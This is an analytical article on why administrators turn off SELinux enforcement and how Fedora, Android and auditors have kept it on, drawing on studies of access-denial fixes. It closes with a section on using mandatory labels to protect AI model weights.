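Both tools also depend on the administrator suspecting SELinux. The setroubleshoot tool can display a warning on a desktop, but most servers don't have a desktop. A reader of Miller's article recommended Cockpit, a web interface that lists denials with suggested fixes. But Miller had been looking in Tomcat's log, and argued that the explanation should have been there.

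Learning that SELinux caused a denial may not persuade an administrator to keep it on. In the 2013 discussion of friendlier errors, Tetsuo Handa warned that clearer messages might only shorten the time until someone ran `setenforce 0`, unless administrators also learned how the machine was configured and how to change it. Handa pointed out that the person who maintains a business system is often not the person who built it, and may be unable to contact them. The results of Shen and colleagues are consistent with this argument, since the messages that nearly eliminated over-granting identified what had refused the access and also gave administrators the information they needed to choose a narrow fix.

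## How administrators respond to a denial, and why

An administrator who knows SELinux has blocked something can correct one file's label, stop enforcement on the whole machine, or do something in between. The table lists the main options for a web server, roughly from narrowest to broadest. The times are rough estimates, not measurements, and assume the administrator has already found the cause.

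| Response | Example | Time | Knowledge needed | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the file's label | `restorecon -v index.html` | A minute | Whether the file's default label is the right one | None, if the new label is right |
| Set a policy switch | `setsebool -P httpd_enable_homedirs on` | A minute or two | The switch's name and what else it allows | Everything the switch covers, here all home directories |
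| Add a rule | audit2allow, then `semodule -i` | Five minutes for a generated rule, hours for a carefully written one | How to read a rule, and whether the program should have the access | One kind of access, from a whole domain to a whole type |
| Make one domain permissive | `semanage permissive -a httpd_t` | A minute | The name of the domain | All SELinux limits on that service |
| Make the machine permissive | `setenforce 0` | Seconds | The command | All SELinux limits on every process |
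| Disable SELinux | Add `selinux=0` to the startup settings and restart | A few minutes | Where the startup settings are | The same, plus logging and labelling |

An administrator who knows which label is wrong can correct it about as quickly as they can make the machine permissive, but tracing a denial to its cause can take hours, as it did for Miller. `setenforce 0` requires no diagnosis because it stops SELinux from blocking anything. It also prevents the next denial, whereas correcting a label solves only one problem.

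Making one domain permissive is a compromise, but the service that loses its limits may be the one that most needs them. For example, a web server that accepts requests from the internet is a likely entry point for an attacker.

### What audit2allow permits

Suppose a company wants its web server to offer an internal site on port 3131. (A port is a numbered channel for network connections.) The policy lets the server listen only on ports with certain labels, such as 80 and 443, so the kernel refuses. Port 3131 has no label of its own and falls under the general type `unreserved_port_t`. From the logged denial, audit2allow writes this rule:

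`allow httpd_t unreserved_port_t : tcp_socket name_bind;`

The site now works, but the server can also listen on tens of thousands of other ports. An intruder who takes over the server could use any of them as a back door, unless a firewall blocks the connection. Ordinary Linux permissions wouldn't help, because by default any program may listen on a port numbered 1024 or higher.

A narrower fix is to give port 3131 the label for web ports:

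`semanage port -a -t http_port_t -p tcp 3131`

This is also a single command, and the site works equally well afterwards. audit2allow can't suggest it because it only writes rules. The administrator has to know that ports have labels and that they can be changed.

The tool's input can also lead it to grant too much access. With the option `-a`, audit2allow reads every denial in the log, so its output may include rules for unrelated programs, or rules that would allow something an intruder attempted and SELinux rightly blocked. An administrator who installs the output without reading it permits all of these actions.

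Professional policy developers take the same shortcut. Im and colleagues say Android's developers commonly collect denials with tools such as audit2allow and "simply create a new policy to allow them". They say this is a security risk and also produces messy rules that are harder to analyse later. A developer who is tired of repeated denials can also replace the list of permissions in a rule with an asterisk, which grants every permission for that class of object.

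### How administrators resolve denials in practice

In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, Xu and colleagues (2017) studied cases from online forums and mailing lists on access control in general rather than SELinux in particular. Many of the security mistakes they found came from trial and error, in which administrators changed settings to get around a denial without understanding its cause. Xu and colleagues argue that a fundamental reason for this trial and error is inadequate feedback from the software.

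Shen and colleagues, citing the study in their work on log messages, report that administrators resolved 38.1% of the cases insecurely. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) gives the same figure for cases that "introduced security misconfigurations". The two descriptions may not be equivalent, because an attempted fix can weaken security without solving the problem. If the count includes failed attempts, fewer than 38.1% of the cases ended with an insecure fix that worked.

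In one case, a user of the file-transfer program Vsftpd could not download a file, and the only explanation in the log was "Permission denied". The administrator let everyone on the machine read, change and execute the file, then made the user its owner, and finally removed a setting so that all users could log in. None of these changes helped, and Shen and colleagues classify two of them as harmful. The cause was the setting `deny_file`, which blocks files whose names match a pattern.

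Advice on fixing a denial can make a system less secure. When Shen and colleagues collected cases for Multiview, they found a forum discussion of an Apache denial in which the top-voted answer was to disable Apache's access control completely. They also cite a diagnostic tool that based its recommendations on past fixes. Its suggestions for a denial included giving every user of the system full privileges.

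People tend to ask for help with problems they could not solve alone, so forums probably contain more than their share of difficult cases. The 38.1% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often administrators mishandle denials at work. It also does not give a separate rate for SELinux, which was involved in 12 of the 112 denials that Shen and colleagues took from forums and mailing lists and managed to reproduce.

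### The Multiview trial

The Multiview tool shows administrators several possible fixes for a denied request and the consequences of each. It works on a copy of the system, turning access checks off and on and repeating the request to find which settings are responsible. It then tries different changes to those settings and discards any that would grant more access than necessary. Finally, it replays other requests to see who else would gain access. The administrator receives a report and chooses among the remaining fixes.

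Shen and colleagues tested Multiview on 20 people, 11 professionals and 9 graduate students in computer science. Each participant had up to 30 minutes for each of five problems, and received Multiview's report for two or three of them. For each problem, 10 people had the report and 10 did not. Everyone could read the logs and use a search engine. A security expert then judged whether each fix suited the situation in the problem description.

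| Problem | Insecure fixes without report | Insecure fixes with report |
|---|---|---|
| User not in the right group for a shared file | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Web server unable to pass through a directory | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| User not in the right group for a web page | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Legitimate network address on a block list | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Access rules combined with the wrong logic | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
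| **All problems** | **22 of 50 (44%)** | **1 of 50 (2%)** |

The report also reduced the average time by 62%, even though participants had to read it.

In the problem with the most mistakes, a student volunteer needed to see this year's applications to a graduate programme, but only admissions officers had access. Four participants added the volunteer to the admissions officers' group, whose members could also read financial records. Two others opened the page to all students. The one person who made a mistake despite having the report ignored its description of the consequences and also added the volunteer to the officers' group.

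The directory problem had a fairly informative log message, which showed that the server lacked permission to search part of the path. Three participants pasted the message into a search engine and copied a command from a forum that gave every user of the machine permission to pass through all the directories involved. Better log messages had nearly eliminated over-granting in the same researchers' earlier trial, but an informative message did not prevent it here.

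Shen and colleagues tested their own tool, Multiview, and relied on one expert's judgement. They also made sure participants could easily tell who was supposed to have access, which administrators often don't know. Multiview could not diagnose any of the 12 SELinux cases. Shen and colleagues propose adding SELinux's own tools, such as audit2allow, but a report that included audit2allow's rules would also include their excess permissions, unless Multiview could offer labels and switches as alternatives.

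### Who notices too much access

Users complain when they can't do their work, so administrators soon learn whether a change has let a blocked user in. But users rarely notice or report that they have too much access, which Shen and colleagues consider one reason excess permissions can go undiscovered until an attacker exploits them. Testing doesn't make up for the lack of complaints. Xiang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* that administrators often don't test access-control changes, or test them by hand with no fixed method.

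*Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) reports the most detailed interviews on how organisations manage access, with 13 people at two universities and three non-profit organisations. Most managed doors, keys and swipe cards, and only a few managed files. One administrator sent the people responsible a monthly list of who had access to what, so that they could check it. Two interviewees who received such lists reviewed them only once or twice a year, and occasionally found someone who should not have had access.

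A few times a year, someone emailed another administrator, Kevin, to ask whether a person they had seen in a room had access to it. On a server, nobody happens to see that a program can read the wrong files, so an administrator would have to look for the excess permission or wait until somebody misused it.

The consequences can be serious. Bauer and colleagues cite the French bank Société Générale, which reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. An employee had moved from monitoring trades to making them and had kept access rights from the old job. Shen's doctoral thesis, *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* (2022), lists seven incidents from 2018 to 2020 caused by access control mistakes, including one that leaked the information of 42,000 hospital patients. The list does not show how many of the mistakes began as a hurried response to a denial.

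### Who decides and who implements

Bauer and colleagues distinguish policy makers, who decide who should have access, from policy implementers, who change the settings. The two are usually different people. Implementers struggled most with knowing what to change and when, and policy makers had little or no ability to see the settings in force.

Specialists at Red Hat or Fedora write most of the SELinux policy, and an application's developers know what access it needs. The administrator who receives the complaint may be neither, but has to decide whether the web server should have the access it requested, and can't tell from a log entry. The administrator can ask the developers and wait, or turn off enforcement and have the application working within a minute.

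The implementers also worried about blame. Most of those interviewed kept a record of who had requested each change, usually the email, in case there was a problem later. Two did not want to share control of a door with another group because they might be blamed for a change they had not made. An administrator who disables SELinux following a vendor's installation guide has similar protection, because the guide is a record of the vendor's recommendation, but one who writes a local rule has no such document.

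None of the implementers liked exceptions to the normal policy, and four tried to ban them. One implementer, Ralf, ran a file server on which each project group shared a folder, but some users wanted private folders within the group. Ralf said that such requests could become "an administrative nightmare" and found it hard to remember which exceptions existed. Local SELinux rules are also exceptions. Administrators have to remember why they added them and check after an update whether they are still needed, which is work they also avoid by turning off enforcement.

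Bauer and colleagues' findings support the general account of divided responsibility and fear of blame, but applying them to SELinux denials is an inference. The researchers did not ask about SELinux, and they did not interview anyone at a for-profit company.

### The compliance budget

Research on other employees suggests that people have a limited willingness to put up with security measures. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits they experienced or expected for themselves, and on those they perceived for the organisation. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a point, after which compliance declines. They argued that an organisation should manage this willingness as a limited budget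 and use it for the measures that matter most.

A set of slides on their work, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, lists costs including mental effort, delays, failed tasks and the work of starting again. According to the slides, perceived costs matter more than measurable ones, and the perceived load builds up from task to task. An administrator may therefore trace the first SELinux denial of the week properly but run `setenforce 0` after the fifth, even if the fifth is no harder to fix.

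The idea is plausible, but 17 interviews can't show where the limit lies or whether each person has a single budget for all security measures. Without a way to measure the budget in advance, one could explain any lapse by saying that the budget had run out. Larger studies support the less specific claim that security competes with other work. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse analysed interviews with 126 employees for *Comply or die is dead* (2013) and found that one reason employees broke the rules was that they saw security as conflicting with productive work.

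Bartsch and Sasse (2013), in *How users bypass access control*, surveyed the experiences of 118 people at a multinational company. Most of their problems with access came from the procedure for changing permissions, which could take a long time, and from inexperienced people making the decisions. Staff got around the controls in ways such as sharing passwords. Bartsch and Sasse recommended simpler procedures, more support for the people who decide on permissions, and guidance on how to break the rules when necessary, since people would break them anyway.

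Those employees could not change the system's permissions, so they borrowed a colleague's password. An administrator can remove the obstacle for everyone on the machine, which makes an administrator's workaround more dangerous than a shared password, although the motive may be the same. In an earlier thesis, *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational*, Bartsch (2012) pointed out that permissions also cause trouble when they stay in place after people stop needing them. A rule that an administrator adds to solve an immediate problem can easily become one of these permissions.

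Administrators who take the shortcut may well care about security. Bondar and Assal (2026), in *Security issues should be addressed immediately regardless of who created it*, interviewed 7 system administrators and surveyed 124 in North America about fixing security flaws. Security was typically at the top of their concerns, but they had other priorities at the same time.

### An example in dollars

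An invented example shows how the interests of an administrator and their organisation can diverge. Suppose that keeping SELinux enforcing on a server reduces the chance of a $100,000 break-in this year by one percentage point, which makes enforcement worth an expected $1,000 to the organisation. A denial has stopped an application, and the administrator, whose time costs $80 an hour, needs three hours to find the cause and fix it properly. The organisation would spend $240 to keep a benefit worth $1,000. But the administrator would suffer only about 1% of the damage from a break-in, through extra work and a worse reputation, so the three hours of work would spare them an expected loss of about $10.

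| | Organisation | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the proper fix | $240 | $240 |
| Expected saving | $1,000 | $10 |
| Net result | +$760 | −$230 |

The organisation should want the proper fix, but the administrator does better by running `setenforce 0`.

One could object that the employer pays for the three hours, so the administrator doesn't really lose $240. The administrator still bears some of the cost, because other work falls behind and users keep asking when the application will be back. Even a small share is enough to change the decision. If *a* is the share of the $240 that the administrator feels personally, the proper fix is worthwhile only if

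*a* × $240 < $10

which means that *a* must be below about 4%.

The administrator's share of the damage could also be higher than 1%. *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues, 2018) describes how the credit agency Equifax blamed an employee after its 2017 data breach. If the full $240 is counted as the cost, the proper fix would pay off only if the administrator expected to bear at least 24% of the damage.

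Reducing the time a fix takes would also change the result. At $80 an hour, $10 pays for seven and a half minutes, so an administrator who can find and set the right switch in five minutes has a personal reason to do so, even if the same people would suffer from a break-in.

Frequent denials can make enforcement a net loss for the organisation too. Five denials a year at $240 each cost $1,200, which is more than the $1,000 that enforcement saves. Unless there were a cheaper option, such as making a single domain permissive, the organisation would be right to turn SELinux off on that server. The research desktops that Peltier's group left without SELinux may have been such a case.

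### What vendors gain

Software vendors have a similar reason to avoid SELinux. A vendor that supports enforcement has to write a policy, test it on every Linux version it supports and answer customers when something fails. Adding a line to the installation guide that tells customers to disable SELinux takes almost no work and prevents those support requests. If disabling it makes a customer's server less secure, the customer suffers most of the damage from a break-in.

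This explanation is an inference from who bears the burden, since vendors seldom give detailed reasons. It fits cPanel's complaint about log entries, which concerns convenience. It also fits Fortinet's exception for customers whose own standards require SELinux, which suggests that vendors can make exceptions for customers who insist. Red Hat has different incentives because SELinux is part of the product it sells.

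### Ignorance and habit as alternative explanations

A simpler explanation is that administrators don't know the narrow fix, or that they switch SELinux off out of habit. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025), an analysis of 316 questions about securing systems on the Stack Exchange websites, offers some support for the first possibility. The people asking had reasons to care about security, because they were worried about attacks or had to meet official requirements, but many had misconceptions or unrealistic expectations. Access control was among the most difficult subjects. Since people post questions when they lack an answer, the study can't show how common this ignorance is among administrators in general.

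The Multiview trial is stronger evidence. Nobody changed the participants' incentives, yet insecure fixes fell from 22 to 1 once a report showed them their options. If people had over-granted only because they didn't care about excess access, the report would have made little difference. But it also saved time, so the trial can't fully separate not knowing the options from not wanting to spend time finding them. Someone who over-grants to avoid a long search no longer needs to when a tool does the searching. The participants also had no impatient users and no other work waiting.

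People who know SELinux well and still loosen it are better evidence that effort matters. The Google engineer who put all of Android's types in one unconfined domain to stop denials was working on the policy itself. Peltier's group knew how to run servers under enforcement but still exempted old code that would have taken months to figure out. Ignorance of SELinux doesn't explain either decision. These are only two cases, though, and experts may behave differently from the many administrators who rarely deal with SELinux.

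Together, the trials suggest that lack of knowledge causes much of the over-granting when people are trying to find a proper fix. The expert cases suggest that knowledge is not enough when the fix takes too long. Better tools and training alone could therefore bring some improvement, but an organisation would still have to give administrators time for the hard cases.

Habit is harder to test because it leads to the same command. The clearest sign would be an administrator who knows how to fix denials but turns SELinux off on every new machine before any occur, and isn't following a guide that requires it. Ife's informal survey of colleagues came close to testing for this. It found a link between understanding SELinux and enabling it, which fits ignorance better than habit, but the evidence is weak.

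## Where enforcement has stayed on

Fedora has shipped with SELinux enforcing by default since November 2004. Its first attempt, earlier that year, failed, and Fedora then reduced what the policy covered. Android later kept nearly complete coverage but did not let phone users switch enforcement off.

### Fedora's retreat from the strict policy

In spring 2004, a test version of Fedora Core 2 enforced a strict policy based largely on an example from the US National Security Agency. One tester, Michael Peters, reported that the default SELinux settings did not work. Peters reinstalled the system with SELinux disabled, found it "quite smooth", and saw little need for SELinux on a single-user desktop with no servers. Smalley (2004), in *FC2T2 install report*, suggested that Peters reconsider.

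After talking to colleagues, Walters (2004) estimated in *please try SELinux again* that "a high percentage" of Fedora's own developers had, like Peters, disabled SELinux during the test. On 20 April the Fedora team announced that the finished version would include SELinux but leave it disabled. Nottingham (2004) wrote in *Fedora Core 2 and SELinux* that enabling it could be "potentially damaging to the aims of both SELinux and Fedora".

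*Have You Driven an SELinux Lately?* (Morris 2008) reports that many applications failed unexpectedly because the policy did not fit the ways people used Linux. Some denials revealed real programming errors, such as programs that left files open for other programs to inherit. But *What is SELinux targeted policy?* (Walsh 2004) also describes conflicts on machines that users had customised in unexpected ways. The developers could fix the hundreds of policy errors that testing had uncovered, but they could not anticipate every customisation. *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3* (Edge 2004) quotes Fedora's FAQ, which concluded that running a strict policy on anything except a default installation would "require local expertise".

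Fedora Core 3 therefore came with the targeted policy, which confined nine background services, including the web server, the time service and the system logger. Almost everything else ran in `unconfined_t`. Writing rules for even nine services took a lot of work. Edge found that the rules for the time service, a fairly simple program, had separate entries for its data file, network port, source of random numbers and every other kind of file it used.

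The targeted policy also gave each confined service a switch that returned it to ordinary Linux permissions. An administrator who could not get Apache to work could exempt Apache and keep the other eight services confined, whereas many people had disabled SELinux altogether under the strict policy.

In exchange, Fedora gave up most of the protection for programs that people use directly. Smalley (2004), in *Core 2 SELinux installation*, quotes Bill Rugolsky's argument that SELinux potentially offered "the greatest benefit and the greatest burden" on the desktop, because attackers would target browsers, email programs and media players. Walsh (2006), in *No more selinux-policy-\*-sources*, compared the targeted policy to a firewall around the user's processes. The policy stops a hijacked web server from reading a user's files, but a malicious program that the user opens from an email runs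 unconfined and can read everything the user's account can.

SELinux policy came to cover more programs once enforcement was on. In *SELinux Year in Review*, Smalley counted about 120 confined domains in early 2006. By April 2008, according to Morris, the shared policy from which distributions build their own supported several hundred applications. Logged-in users were still unconfined.

### Fedora's own servers

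The team that runs the Fedora project's servers turned on SELinux enforcement one group of machines at a time. According to the first entry in Fedora's ticket for the work, the team had "resolved" earlier problems by disabling SELinux. The work was under way by May 2008 and continued past October 2012.

The team ran machines in permissive mode, collected the denials and went through them with Walsh, eventually sending Walsh the full list every week. Most of the fixes were narrow:

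- On the server through which administrators logged in, a policy update with thousands of corrections removed most or all of the denials.
- The application servers kept web programs in `/srv/web`, where the standard policy did not expect them, so the team gave those directories the right labels.
- The proxy servers, which pass web requests on to other machines, needed two switches, a label for ports 8081 to 8089 and one custom policy module.

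Walsh also fixed some of the problems in the standard policy, so that other users would not have to solve them again. The team put its labels and switches into Puppet, a tool that applies the same settings to many machines. When a machine had gone months without a denial, the team set it to enforcing mode. A trial this long catches occasional jobs that a short recording of a program's behaviour can miss.

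An early status list in the ticket names about 150 machines, and a later entry gives totals for 375.

| | Enforcing | Permissive | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier list | Just under half | About a third | Just under a fifth |
| Later count | 207 (55%) | 166 (44%) | 2 (1%) |

The enforcing share rose only slightly, but 115 of the permissive machines in the later count were builders, which compile Fedora's software packages. Without them, 207 of 260 machines (80%) were enforcing. According to the ticket's closing note, the team was installing all new machines in enforcing mode and had moved the builders "to permissive fine". The builders were already permissive, so the writer may have meant "enforcing".

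In the earlier list, all eight proxy servers were enforcing and all ten application servers were still permissive. The same people managed both groups under the same policy, but the application servers ran Fedora's own programs in unusual locations. This fits the view that varied work makes enforcement harder, although the team may have been more cautious with the application servers.

The work could be slow even with expert help. Around October 2012, almost every server was logging the same denial, in which a monitoring program could not read disk status. One contributor spent two months "desperately poking around" and suspected that Puppet was not delivering the team's settings to some machines. A colleague found that at least one of those machines was receiving them, and suggested asking Walsh. Few organisations can send their denials to one of the policy's main developers. The ticket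 also doesn't record how many hours the project took, so it is unclear whether the same method would be worthwhile elsewhere.

### Android

Google also introduced enforcement in stages. The table draws on Smalley (2014) and the Android Open Source Project's documentation.

| Android version | Year | State of SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 2012 | Disabled |
| 4.3 | 2013 | Permissive, with every domain unconfined |
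| 4.4 | 2013 | Enforcing for four system services, permissive for everything else |
| 5.0 | 2014 | Enforcing for everything, with more than 60 domains |

Samsung moved to enforcing mode faster than Google. It included SELinux in permissive mode on the Galaxy S4, then switched to enforcing mode in its versions of Android 4.3, leaving only the kernel and the first startup process unconfined. Yu and colleagues report that more than 98% of Android devices used SELinux by September 2020.

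Google's engineers write Android's basic SELinux policy, and manufacturers add rules for their own hardware and software. The Android Open Source Project's *9.7. Security Features*, part of the compatibility rules for Android 12.1, requires manufacturers to set the whole device to enforcing mode and forbids permissive domains. Manufacturers must also keep all of Google's neverallow rules, and their policy must compile with them. Google's compatibility tests check these rules again on the finished device.

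Android phone owners don't normally have root access, so they can't run `setenforce 0`, and they rarely have a reason to. Nobody has to write a policy for each app they install, because Android puts ordinary apps in a shared domain called `untrusted_app`. App developers test on phones that already enforce the policy, and the manufacturer's engineers can find and fix most denials before anyone buys the phone.

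*Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (2015), a manual study of manufacturers' policies for Android 5.0, warned that the difficulty of writing policy and the rush to market could lead those engineers to make mistakes. In *SELint*, Reshetova, Bonazzi and Asokan (2016) summarise the common patterns: manufacturers left many objects with general default types, put their own apps into existing domains with more access than the apps needed, forgot to remove useless rules, and sometimes gave extra permissions to `untrusted_app`.

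Yu and colleagues looked for such problems in the rules they had extracted from manufacturers' copies of Android. They used a classifier, a program that learned from Google's policy which kinds of access Google allows and forbids. It flagged 7,111 of the manufacturers' rules as potentially risky or unnecessary. The flagged share of the permissions that manufacturers had added changed as follows:

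| Android version | Flagged share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 6 | 12.9% |
| 7 | 7.8% |
| 8 | 10.3% |
| 9 | 19.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives 17.8% for Android 9.) The researchers suggest that the increase after Android 7 may be due to Google separating its own policy from the manufacturers' in Android 8, which made manufacturers maintain more rules themselves. But the classifier compares every manufacturer's policy with Google's, so a manufacturer's rule could be flagged without having changed, because Google had tightened its own policy. The figures therefore don't prove that manufacturers became more careless.

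Some of the individual mistakes are clear. In 308 cases, phones for sale had a rule that Google had meant only for test versions. Another rule let the startup process reload the policy, and attackers had used it to get around SELinux. Google removed that rule by Android 6, but some phones still had it in Android 7 and 8. To show that such rules mattered, the researchers took control of a phone's screen-lock password and communicated with a camera without asking for permission. They reported problems to seven manufacturers, and four had confirmed them by publication.

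One flagged rule allowed every process to read certain links belonging to every other process. A person probably wrote this rule by hand, though Yu and colleagues suggest that policy writers may produce such rules by accepting the output of audit2allow. The rule uses the attribute `domain` to cover all processes at once. The denials that audit2allow works from contain specific types, and Reshetova and colleagues point out that generated rules do not use attributes.

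Android has kept enforcement on, but engineers may still be tempted to take shortcuts. An engineer who cannot make a domain permissive can still add a broad rule, and the neverallow rules cover only the kinds of access Google thought to forbid. Even so, a broad rule usually affects only a few domains, rather than all of them as `setenforce 0` does.

### Audit rules and new defaults

Administrators can still switch SELinux off on ordinary Linux servers, but an audit can make that harder to justify. The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes configuration guides for military systems. DISA's *RHEL 10 must use a Linux Security Module configured to enforce limits* (2026) tells the auditor to run `getenforce`, which prints the current mode, and to check the configuration file. Any setting other than enforcing is a medium-severity finding.

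This check gives administrators a personal reason to keep SELinux on, because a report now names their machine if the protection is missing. But the check covers only the mode of the whole machine. If an administrator has made the web server's domain permissive, `getenforce` still prints "Enforcing" and the machine passes. A machine also passes if an administrator has installed a rule that permits far too much. There are no figures on how many machines fail the check, or how many administrators change their settings because of it.

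More distributions now start with SELinux in enforcing mode. SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16.0, released in 2025, enforces the targeted policy by default. openSUSE Tumbleweed began doing the same for new installations that year, while existing ones kept AppArmor.

Kernel developers also removed one method of turning SELinux off, the runtime disable option, in version 6.4 (2023). The option let the system unload SELinux during startup, after the kernel had loaded it, and the configuration line `SELINUX=disabled` depended on it. Removing it let the developers protect the kernel's list of security checks from changes after startup, which makes attacks harder. Administrators can still use `selinux=0` or `setenforce 0`, so the removal did little to stop them.

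Fedora's history suggests that users leave default enforcement on only if the policy causes few enough denials. Enforcement was the default in the Core 2 test, and many developers turned it off. Core 3 again enforced by default, but with a much narrower policy. In early 2008, about 94% of the Fedora 8 machines in the Smolt survey had SELinux enabled. The comparison is rough because Fedora 8 users had better tools, and many of those machines had reported just after installation.

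Defaults also take a long time to reach existing machines. Walters had to ask people upgrading to Core 3 to undo their old settings by hand, because a machine with `selinux=0` in its startup settings would not apply the new policy. Oracle's Exadata machines likewise keep their previous mode after an update. A new default mainly affects people who install a fresh system and have no strong reason to change the setting. These people may be the majority, but the available counts don't follow the same machines over time, so the counts cannot show how many people keep the default after an application fails.

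### Tools that check or write policy

Another way to keep enforcement on is to make policy work easier. SELint, the tool that Reshetova and colleagues built, checks Android policies for common mistakes. An expert sets it up once, and other developers run it on their changes before submitting them. One of its functions ranks rules by risk so that a reviewer can start with the most worrying ones. It gives the process's domain and the target's type up to 30 points each and calculates

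risk = *C* × (domain points + type points) / 60

where *C* depends on the most sensitive permission in the rule. It is 1 for permissions such as writing and executing, 0.9 for reading and 0.5 for searching a directory. A rule that lets `untrusted_app` search a directory of security files scores 0.5 × (30 + 30) / 60 = 0.5. A rule that lets it execute general system files scores 1.

The points reflect the judgement of whoever configured the tool, and Reshetova and colleagues warn that a low score does not mean a rule is safe. Three experts from three companies, who volunteered through a specialist mailing list, tried SELint. All three found it easy to use and valuable for their work, and one used it to find domains with too much access. This sample is too small to show that SELint reduces mistakes, and the researchers did not compare policies written with and without it.

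Yu and colleagues' classifier matched Google's decision 98.5% of the time on parts of Google's policy that it had not seen, compared with 83.3% for an older method. It was less reliable on a manufacturer's additions. The researchers checked one Huawei phone by hand, where they judged 11% of the flagged permissions to be false alarms and could not decide on another 12%. A list of flagged permissions could save a reviewer a lot of time, but the reviewer would still have to check each entry.

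Jain and colleagues report 95% accuracy for a neural network that sorts SELinux rules into types of error. They trained and tested it on at most 455 rules, which they had made up from patterns in Fedora's and Ubuntu's policies, and did not test it on a complete policy from a working system. In an earlier version with 16 categories, the best accuracy was 87%, and no model detected more than a quarter of the cases in which a system process lacked access to a file it needed. Such missing access causes the denials that administrators have to fix. The researchers then merged this category with three similar ones and combined several others, leaving 10. Some of the rise to 95% must come from the easier task, because confusing two merged categories no longer counts as an error.

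These tools look for problems in existing rules. Language models could also write the rules. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) investigates whether they can write policies for cloud services from a description of what to allow and deny. *Reparo* (2026) combines generating access control policies with validating them. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) considers language models unreliable on their own for security policies. It attributes the errors in an experiment with Amazon's cloud permissions largely to imprecise or incomplete prompts.

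Nobody appears to have measured how often a language model's SELinux rules grant too much. The closest case in the trials described earlier is the Seccomp developer whose first filter from ChatGPT allowed everything by default, but one filter is little evidence about SELinux or newer models. Models have improved a lot since 2025. A current model could read a program's source code and documentation to work out what the program needs, whereas audit2allow uses only the log. The model could then suggest a label or switch instead of a new rule. But if the user doesn't say whether the web server should read staff home directories, even a very capable model has to ask or guess.

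### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in who writes the policy, how varied the work is, who can switch enforcement off and who deals with denials.

| Case | Who writes the policy | Variety of work | Who can switch it off | Who deals with denials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedora Core 2 test | Security specialists and volunteers | High, and the policy covers all of it | Each machine's owner | Mostly the owner | Fedora disabled it by default |
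| Fedora Core 3 | Fedora and Red Hat developers | High, but the policy covers only nine services | Each machine's owner, for one service or all | The owner, with switches and policy updates | On by default |
| Fedora's own servers | Red Hat, with local additions | Moderate | The server team | The team and Walsh, before enforcement | 80% enforcing, not counting builders |
| Android 5.0 and later | Google and manufacturers | Low for system software, with apps in shared domains | Normally nobody after the phone is sold | Engineers, mostly before sale | Enforcing on nearly all devices |
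| US military servers with Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 | Red Hat, with local additions | Varies | Administrators, at the cost of an audit finding | Administrators | Unknown |

In the cases where enforcement lasted, either the policy did not restrict the most varied work or someone with the right knowledge dealt with most denials before they could interrupt anyone. Peltier's research group at Simon Fraser University also fits this pattern, with enforcement on nearly all of its servers and none of its desktops. Having experts write the policy was not enough, since specialists also wrote most of the policy that failed in 2004. Enforcement can last even where administrators are able to switch it off, as Fedora's server team could have done at any time by running `setenforce 0`.

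Five cases cannot show how much each feature matters, particularly because the features tend to occur together. Android differs from the Fedora Core 2 test in all four, so its success could be due to any of them. The most useful comparison is between Fedora's proxy and application servers, which had the same policy and administrators, but it involves only 18 machines. The five cases also left good records, whereas an organisation that tried a staged rollout and gave up may never have written about it.

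SELinux can protect very little even when it stays in enforcing mode. In SUSE's example of a correctly configured enforcing server, the remote-login service is confined, but the administrator's session runs in the unconfined domain, `unconfined_t`. Android 5.0 enforced SELinux on every process while Google was still removing the unconfined domain from its policy.

There is some evidence that the policy helps where it confines programs. Morris refers to documented cases in which SELinux protected machines from real attacks, and Yu and colleagues cite a study that found Android 8's official policy could block almost half of kernel bugs. Neither result applies to a program in an unconfined domain. An administrator can see how much of a machine the policy covers by running `ps -eZ`, which lists the domain of every running process.

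## What the record predicts for mandatory labels on machine-learning research engineers

An AI developer could use SELinux to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The developer would label all of these files, and a central policy would specify which programs and people may read or copy them.

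The policy might include two rules like these (the type names are made up, and a real policy would need more permissions):

```
allow trainer_t weights_t : file { create open read write };
neverallow { domain -trainer_t -inference_t } weights_t : file read;
```

The allow rule lets the training program read weights and save new checkpoints. The neverallow rule stops policy writers from letting any other program read them, except the one that runs the finished model for users.

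The rules are short, but the developer also has to decide how finely to divide the researchers' own programs. By default, all the scripts a researcher runs would share one domain, say `research_t`. If `research_t` can read the weights, researchers will encounter few denials, but any malicious library they install can read the weights too. If `research_t` can't read the weights, policy specialists have to set up a separate domain for each kind of script that needs them.

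### What RAND and AI developers have published

The closest published plan is RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which covers the techniques behind AI models rather than the weights. It defines five levels of security. Level three is meant to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. At this level, each sensitive file has a label for its project and secrecy, and the operating system uses the labels to limit which processes can read or change the file. A footnote suggests doing this with "advanced SELinux configurations".

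Level four is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. It adds mandatory access control that prevents even privileged users on one project from reading another project's files. The kernel also tracks copies, exports and other files derived from a sensitive file, and blocks them from reaching unapproved destinations unless someone grants an explicit, logged exemption.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level three to start limiting how flexibly people can work. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether the measures that most reduce productivity were justified, although both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security was expensive. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research, so the discussion included few of the people who would have to work under the labels.

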